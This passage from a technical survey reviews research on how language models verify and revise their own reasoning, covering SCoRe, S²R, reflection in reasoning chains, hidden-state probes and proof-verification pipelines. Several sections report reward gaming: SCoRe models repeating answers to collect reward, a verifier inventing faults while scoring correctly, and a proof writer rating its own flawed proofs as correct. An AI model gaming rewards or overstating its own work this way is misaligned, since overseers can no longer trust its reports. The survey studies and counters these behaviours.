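where *e*₋ is the false rejection rate and *e*₊ the false acceptance rate. The fraction in brackets is the chance that an accepted step is right. It is at least *μ* exactly when *e*₋ + *e*₊ ≤ 1, meaning that the judge accepts right steps at least as often as wrong ones. If *μ* is 0.8, *e*₋ is 0.3 and *e*₊ is 0.2, checks raise accuracy on a ten-step problem from 11% to 50%. A successful solution then takes about 17 attempted steps on average instead of ten.

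This requirement is much weaker than the break-even rule for correction loops, where a judge that rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones can still lower accuracy. The theorem assumes that every retry is as likely to be right as the first try. Retrying a right step can still produce a wrong one, but correct rejections make up for this loss if the judge rejects wrong steps at least as often as right ones. In the correction loop with the 60% and 10% rejection rates, revisions were right much less often than first answers, so each false rejection lowered accuracy more.

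Real models get a limited number of retries and tend to fail again where they have failed before. The smallest multiplication model easily met the bound, with a false rejection rate of 38% and a false acceptance rate of 4%, but checking still lowered its accuracy by eight points. Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false rejections becomes stricter if a rejected attempt is a sign that the model will struggle with the next one.

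Sudoku models also benefited from backtracking, in which the model returns to an earlier step after several rejections. With detailed labels, backtracking raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.9% to 70.7%. It didn't help with multiplication. A faulty Sudoku grid may visibly break a rule, but the model can find a mistake in a running total only by recalculating the earlier steps.

Reinforcement learning then raised the 4-million-parameter model's accuracy on the harder multiplications from 62.2% to 77.0%, while its judging got worse. False rejections fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, but false acceptances rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. Balanced accuracy therefore dropped from 87% to 71%, a decline that final accuracy alone would not have shown. The share of the model's proposed steps that were correct rose from 77.6% to 89.9%, so it had fewer errors to catch, and accepting almost everything did less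 harm.

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues let the model choose whether to check each step and replaced its verdicts with artificial ones that had fixed error rates. The model learned to check 59.8% of its steps when the false rejection rate was 10%, but stopped checking entirely when the rate was 40%.

### Training revision without a verdict

A model trained to revise can also learn to stop revising. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini models to make two attempts at each problem. Their method, SCoRe, prompts the model to revise in general terms, without a verdict on the first attempt. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH 500 as percentages of all problems.

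| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained on both corrections and pairs of right answers never turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one, on its second attempt. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for this tendency to make only superficial changes or none. The model also got worse at correcting its own new wrong answers as it learned to imitate fixed pairs, while getting better at correcting those in the data.

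Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch between the errors in the training data and the errors the model makes, but the model can still learn not to revise. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model could earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

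SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore has to improve its second attempts without simply writing better first ones. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = *α* × (correctness of second answer − correctness of first answer)

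Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The revision also receives a bonus of *α* for fixing a wrong answer, −*α* for spoiling a right one, and 0 for leaving correctness unchanged, where *α* is ideally greater than 1. If these rewards are simply added, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores higher than two right answers, which could encourage poor first attempts. There was no sign of this on MATH, where first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

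Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On the programming test HumanEval, where Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came instead from correcting more wrong answers (7.3 of 9.2 points). Neither result shows how much the model's judgement improved, because there are no verdicts to examine.

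One ablation separates solving from revising. Training only the first attempt raised its accuracy to 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% on the second attempt, so learning to solve had not taught the model to revise successfully. Removing SCoRe's first stage cut the gain from revision to 2.2 points, and removing its bonus cut the gain to 2.6. Both parts of the method therefore help, but these tests don't show whether they improve judging or revising.

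Yang and colleagues use a simpler method, confidence-and-critique tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model a question and trains it to give the right answer. Their method also shows it an earlier answer, and trains it to give the right final answer whether the earlier one was right or wrong. They report that accuracy after revision was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and that the confidence and critique scores both rose, whereas prompting had raised one while lowering the other.

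These training examples resemble the mixed pairs that made Gemini stop correcting its answers, so such data doesn't always cause this collapse. But both scores measure judging and revising together, and the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows only a combined gain.

### Rewarding verdicts and answers together

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly trains a model in both self-verification and self-correction. The model alternates between solutions and verifications in a single response, writing a new solution whenever it judges the last one incorrect and stopping when it judges one correct.

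Training begins with example traces built from the model's own attempts. A trace has up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a verification that rejects it, and ends with a correct solution and a verification that accepts it. Traces for harder problems include more wrong solutions. The model learns to imitate all the verifications but only the final solution, so it doesn't practise writing wrong ones. This stage uses between 3,111 and 4,614 traces per model.

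Reinforcement learning follows, in one of two versions. The outcome-level version gives the whole response +1 if the last solution is right and −1 otherwise. The process-level version gives each solution +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and gives each verdict +1 if it judges the solution correctly and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly, wrongly rejects its solution, solves the problem correctly again and accepts the second solution. The outcome-level version gives all four steps +1, including the false rejection. The process-level version gives them +1, −1, +1 and +1.

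To determine which rewards are above average, the process-level version also compares each solution or verdict with others that came after the same sequence of rewards, such as those for a wrong solution followed by a right verdict. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | After example traces | Process-level rewards | Outcome-level rewards |
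|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

The jump from 35.6% to 59.3% may have little to do with self-correction. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model without instruction training, and fine-tuning it on the same number of long solutions from another model raised its average to 58.4%.

Ma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's verdicts more accurate, and that the model corrected more wrong answers and changed fewer right ones to wrong ones. Process-level rewards improved verdict accuracy more, but outcome-level rewards gave slightly higher final accuracy. No run rewarded only verdicts or only solutions, although process-level rewards would make this easy, so these results also show only the gain from training both together.

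The study does isolate one choice within judging. On MATH 500, Ma and colleagues tested both having the model solve the problem again and having it check the answer another way. The table shows verdicts on first answers, in percent.

| Model | Right answers accepted: re-solving | Right answers accepted: other check | Wrong answers rejected: re-solving | Wrong answers rejected: other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
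| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3 | 77.3 | 67.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 90.2 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 68.0 |

Re-solving was biased towards judging answers correct. It accepted more right answers for all three models but rejected fewer wrong ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that the earlier solution influences the new one, so the model repeats its mistake. For Llama and Qwen2.5-Math, the two methods had almost the same balanced accuracy, so changing the method mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

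Over all verdicts, including those on later attempts, re-solving was right 73–80% of the time and the other check 58–66%. The other check had done better on first answers, so it apparently became much less reliable after a failed attempt. Ma and colleagues still used it for all their training because its errors were more balanced. They had to filter the examples because existing models often re-solved the problem even when told not to.

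In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) found the same bias when checking answers to questions about images. Direct derivation tended to confirm answers, while proof by contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on 5,000 examples made with GPT-4o, then with preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. They chose the response pairs with help from a stronger model.

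| Training stage | Errors detected | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average accuracy on six image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 57.9% |
| After imitation | 61.9% | 16.8% | 5.3% | 59.8% |
| After preference training | 69.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% | 62.5% |

Imitation training made the model more likely to change its answers, including correct ones, and preference training partly undid that damage. Both stages trained judging and revising together, so the figures don't show how much each skill contributed to the 4.6-point rise in accuracy.

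### Training detection and repair at each step

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies preference training to individual reasoning steps. In the first stage, the model receives the correct opening steps of a solution and learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second stage, the last step it receives is wrong, and it learns to prefer a phrase that flags the error, followed by a corrected step, to a continuation that builds on the error. A variant adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error.

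Each preferred response both flags the error and corrects it, so this training can't separate detection from revision. The first stage, an existing method called Step-DPO, is still a useful baseline. Across seven models, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. The full method without explanations raised it by 1.1 and 0.7 points, so training in self-correction added only 0.2 and 0.4.

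The paper's ablation removes the first stage of training instead. Without that stage, self-correction training left two Qwen2-7B models less accurate on MATH than they were before any training. This suggests that these models needed to get better at writing single steps before they could benefit from learning to correct them. The ablation doesn't compare detection with repair.

The paper also compares its step-level method with a supervised version of S²R on Llama 3.1 8B. The S²R model flagged 54.6% of its errors and scored 48.7% on MATH. The step-level model scored higher, at 51.0%, although it flagged only 33.2% of its errors. The detection rates aren't strictly comparable because each model judged its own mistakes.

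In one printed example, two models detect the same error, but only the one trained in self-correction fixes it. A custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, and the task is to find what percentage of the day is spent cleaning. The work takes 20 hours. A Qwen2-7B model without the self-correction training divided this by a single eight-hour day and got 250%. It flagged the result as impossible but kept repeating the same calculation. The trained model made the same mistake and misdiagnosed it more than once, then counted all five days, or 40 hours, and reached the correct answer of 50%.

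## Judging and revising within a single chain of thought

The Qwen2-7B model judged and revised its work in one stretch of text when it flagged its own impossible percentage and recalculated it. Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, do the same over thousands of tokens. They reach an answer, write "wait", check it, perhaps try another method, and then settle on a final answer. No prompt marks where solving ends and judging or revising begins, so researchers have to identify the steps from the finished text.

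### Finding the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave a second language model the problem and the chain of thought with its lines numbered, and had it list every line that states a candidate answer. The second model only has to recognise what the question asks for, not solve the problem. If the question asks for the last three digits of a number and a line gives the number as 123456, the model records 456. A program then compares each candidate with the answer key. Human checkers agreed with about 94% of the 426 candidates they examined.

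Everything in a chain of thought after the first candidate answer counts as reflection. Across eight open reasoning models and five mathematics test sets, more than 90% of steps from one candidate answer to the next kept the same answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% of steps turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Those shares make reflection look less useful than it is. Under the extraction prompt, each line that repeats an answer gets a new entry, so "therefore the answer is 38" can count as a confirmation even if the model checked nothing. Most first answers were also right, which left little to correct. Comparing accuracy at the first candidate with accuracy at the end avoids both problems. The table gives averages over the five test sets, in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the published results, and the correction rate is the lowest that could have produced the gain.

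| Model | Accuracy at first candidate | Final accuracy | Minimum correction rate | Share of tokens after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 | 30 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 | 15 |

Reflection therefore corrected at least one in seven wrong first answers for four of these models, although it raised their accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.5 points. Some of the gain may come from mistakes in extracting answers, which can make a correct first answer look wrong.

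The method also misses any correction made before the first candidate answer. A model can correct an algebra error long before it has an answer to the whole problem, and Kang and colleagues count that correction as forward reasoning. Their finding that a model seldom changes an answer once it has written one therefore applies only to complete answers.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses a rule that takes less compute. The rule splits the chain at line breaks or words such as "wait" and finds the earliest piece that contains the final answer. It can measure how much text follows that answer, but it can't find a first answer that the model later replaced.

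### What cutting off the later text costs

Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector that stops the model as soon as a candidate answer appears. With Qwen3-8B, this saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, or about a quarter more wrong answers. They then added a second classifier that used only the question to predict whether reflection would help, and if so, the program let the chain run to the third candidate. This raised accuracy to 81.8% and reduced the saving to 24.5%. The later text evidently improves accuracy, but removing all of it can't show whether the improvement came from a check or a second derivation.

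Training on chains with more reflection mostly improved the models' first answers. The team fine-tuned two models on chains that ended after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on chains with six candidates raised accuracy by 4.05 points over training on chains with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Training on verdicts improved solving in a similar way.

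Training on more examples of genuine corrections didn't improve a model's ability to correct itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9%, whether none or all of the training chains contained a correction. Reinforcement learning also had little effect on correction. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points but its gain from reflection by only 0.1 points.

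### Verdicts in the hidden states

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each token, may contain a judgment of its answer that never appears in its text. To look for one, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the chains of thought of six open reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answer in each piece as right or wrong. They then trained a probe, a very small classifier, to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the piece.

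For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probe scored a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time on MATH and 67% on logic puzzles, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on GSM8K did so only 56% of the time on the logic puzzles, so it was not detecting a general signal of correctness.

The probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. On MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at the end. However, about 77% of this model's answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the probe was at the end. The early signal may also reflect the problem's difficulty, since the probe could predict a wrong answer from a hidden state that encodes only that the problem is hard. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would test whether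 the probe detects more than difficulty.

The signal was still good enough to use for deciding when to stop. When a program ended the chain as soon as the probe's confidence passed 0.85, accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full chains, and the model used 24% fewer tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to five points less accurate for the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't make full use of that information. The experiment supports the claim that the models keep writing after the information is available, but a probe can't show whether they use it.

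The same method worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning training. The comparison is uneven because this model produced one answer per problem for training the probe, while the reasoning model produced about six.

### The same error in someone else's words

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model fails to correct an error because it can't or because the error is in its own text. He put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The 2,047 test items range from "1 + 1 is 3" to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions. His measure is

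blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but 21% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they recovered more often from errors in their own replies.

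Part of this gap may come from models ending their replies too soon rather than from failing to recognize errors. A mistake in the user's message requires a reply, whereas a reply that already contains an answer can look finished. In the printed 1 + 1 example, the model ended its turn after the wrong answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prevents the model from stopping there, and it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

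Every item contains an error, so the test can't measure how many right answers would become wrong if "Wait" were added. Planted errors also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, regardless of who seemed to have written them.

Tsui then changed the hidden states directly, subtracting the average difference between the two versions at one layer while the model processed an error in its own reply. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, corrected errors more often as the change got stronger, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. This is causal evidence that a model's internal record of whose turn it is affects correction. The word "Wait" barely moved the hidden states in that direction, so it must work differently.

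Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The test problems were mostly about mathematics, but more than 98% of the traces were not, so the model probably learned a habit of rechecking rather than new mathematics.

### Does a written check cause the change?

When a model writes a check and then gives a new answer, the check may have caused the change, or the model may already have been about to change its answer when it wrote "wait". Counting changes between candidate answers can't distinguish these cases. Cutting off the chain shows that the later text as a whole affects the answer. Adding "Wait" shows that a prompt to continue can cause a correction, but the word contains no verdict and doesn't locate an error.

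Editing the check would directly test whether it causes the model to revise its answer. An experimenter would keep a chain up to its first candidate answer and then let the model continue from four versions: one with the original check, one with the check's conclusion reversed, one with neutral text of the same length, and one with nothing added. If a false "this is wrong" made the model abandon right answers and the neutral text didn't, the written verdict would be causing the change. If the model changed its answer equally often in all four versions, the check would accompany the changes without causing them. Running the test from both right and wrong candidates would also give separate correction and corruption rates for each kind of verdict.

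Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Yu and colleagues replaced a small model's verdicts with artificial ones, but a program acted on them, so the model could not ignore them. Li and Li applied the same kind of control to a revision prompt by replacing a correct error message with one from another problem.

### Adding a loop to a model that already reasons

An outside correction loop may add little if reasoning models already check their work. In the SETS experiments, a loop around a reasoning model beat majority voting by 3.3 points on average. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of loops on CorrectBench, a benchmark with about 100 questions from each of seven test sets. It concludes that reasoning models gain only marginally from the loops and take much longer to answer.

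The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the four models they class as reasoning models. In RCI, the model looks for problems in its answer and then improves it. In CoVe, it writes and answers questions that test its answer. Self-Refine is a plain loop of feedback and revision.

| Model and test | Single answer | RCI | CoVe | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
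| DeepSeek-V3, MATH | 85.0 | 86.1 | 72.7 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPQA | 31.4 | 27.2 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 63.4 | 57.0 | 93.6 | 83.8 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH | 73.8 | 61.9 | 66.1 | 81.4 |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 10.9 | 13.4 | 24.6 | 26.4 |

These results don't support a general conclusion about reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on R1's output, but Tsui treats a later version of V3 as a non-reasoning model. Tie and colleagues tested R1 and o3-mini, which do reason at length, but only without a loop.

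QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, and two of the loops raised its GSM8K score by 20 and 30 points. But its single answers scored only 63.4%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.6% in the same benchmark. On GPQA, which normally has four options, QwQ-32B scored less than half of what guessing would give. Cut-off or unreadable answers most likely explain these low scores, and much of the gain may therefore come from repaired formatting.

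CorrectBench reports separate correction and corruption rates only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three of the harder test sets. CoVe corrected 40.8% of the model's wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

### Separate roles for hard proofs

For olympiad and research mathematics, developers have gone back to separate calls for solving, judging and revising, partly because a single call can run out of thinking tokens. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used all 32,768 of its thinking tokens on the first attempt at a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A second call gives the model another 32,768 tokens.

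Their pipeline first has the model write a solution and improve it once. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, then checks the solution line by line. Its instructions forbid it to correct anything, which keeps judging apart from revising. It must sort each fault into one of two kinds:

- A critical error breaks the argument, so the verifier skips every later step that depends on it.
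- A justification gap is a claim that may be true but lacks a proper argument. The verifier assumes the claim and checks the rest.

The result is a list of faults, each with an explanation. An optional extra call removes false alarms. The reviser then revises the solution using this list. If it rejects an item, it rewrites the passage in question to make it clearer. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks.

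With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025. When each model wrote 32 solutions and picked the best, the scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. The comparison shows that the procedure as a whole helps, but the prompts, the amount of thinking and the use of revision all differ between the two setups. Huang and Yang say that the verifier seldom misses critical errors, but they have no measurements of this.

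In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that receives a problem, a proof and a marking scheme, and returns a list of faults and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They first rewarded it for scores close to those of human experts. But it could get the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore trained a meta-verifier, which receives the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and checks whether the reported faults exist. Adding its ratings to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate.

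This comes close to separating the quality of critiques from the accuracy of verdicts. However, the same meta-verifier both rewarded the improvement and measured it, and Shao and colleagues don't report whether the better critiques led to better revisions.

The proof writer had the weakness that this kind of separation is meant to avoid. When it wrote a proof and judged it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

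0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-analysis)

A worthless proof scores 0.24 if it comes with an honest and well-argued self-assessment, and 0 if it comes with a claim of perfection. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1.

In the simpler of two tests, the trained model received its previous proof and self-analysis and tried again, up to eight attempts in total. Proof quality rose with the number of attempts on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. But the team's own verifier graded the proofs, and the test didn't compare these retries with fresh attempts.

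The second test used far more computation. In separate calls, one model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times, writing an analysis each time. The 64 best proofs were selected for revision, each paired with eight of its analyses, mostly ones that reported faults. Each revision call received one proof and one analysis. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that the model had solved five of the six IMO problems and 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs of the other problems.

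Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same division to research problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as a generator, a verifier and a reviser built on Gemini Deep Think. The paper reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a test called FirstProof. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia also searches the web to check theorems and references. Because these checks use information from outside the model, its success is weaker evidence for self-verification alone.

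*QED* (2026), an open system for research proofs, separates the prover from the verifier because a shared context had led to circular reasoning. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. Because the sample is small, the true share of bad proofs among those accepted could still be as high as 16% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The count also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

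The division of roles was still common in late 2026. *Turing Agent* (2026), published in November, describes several mathematics agents that repeatedly write, critique and revise proofs. Two of them, Danus and Ansatz, also store intermediate claims, and a language model decides which ones to accept. Accepting a false claim can do more harm there than in a single correction loop, because later proofs may build on it.
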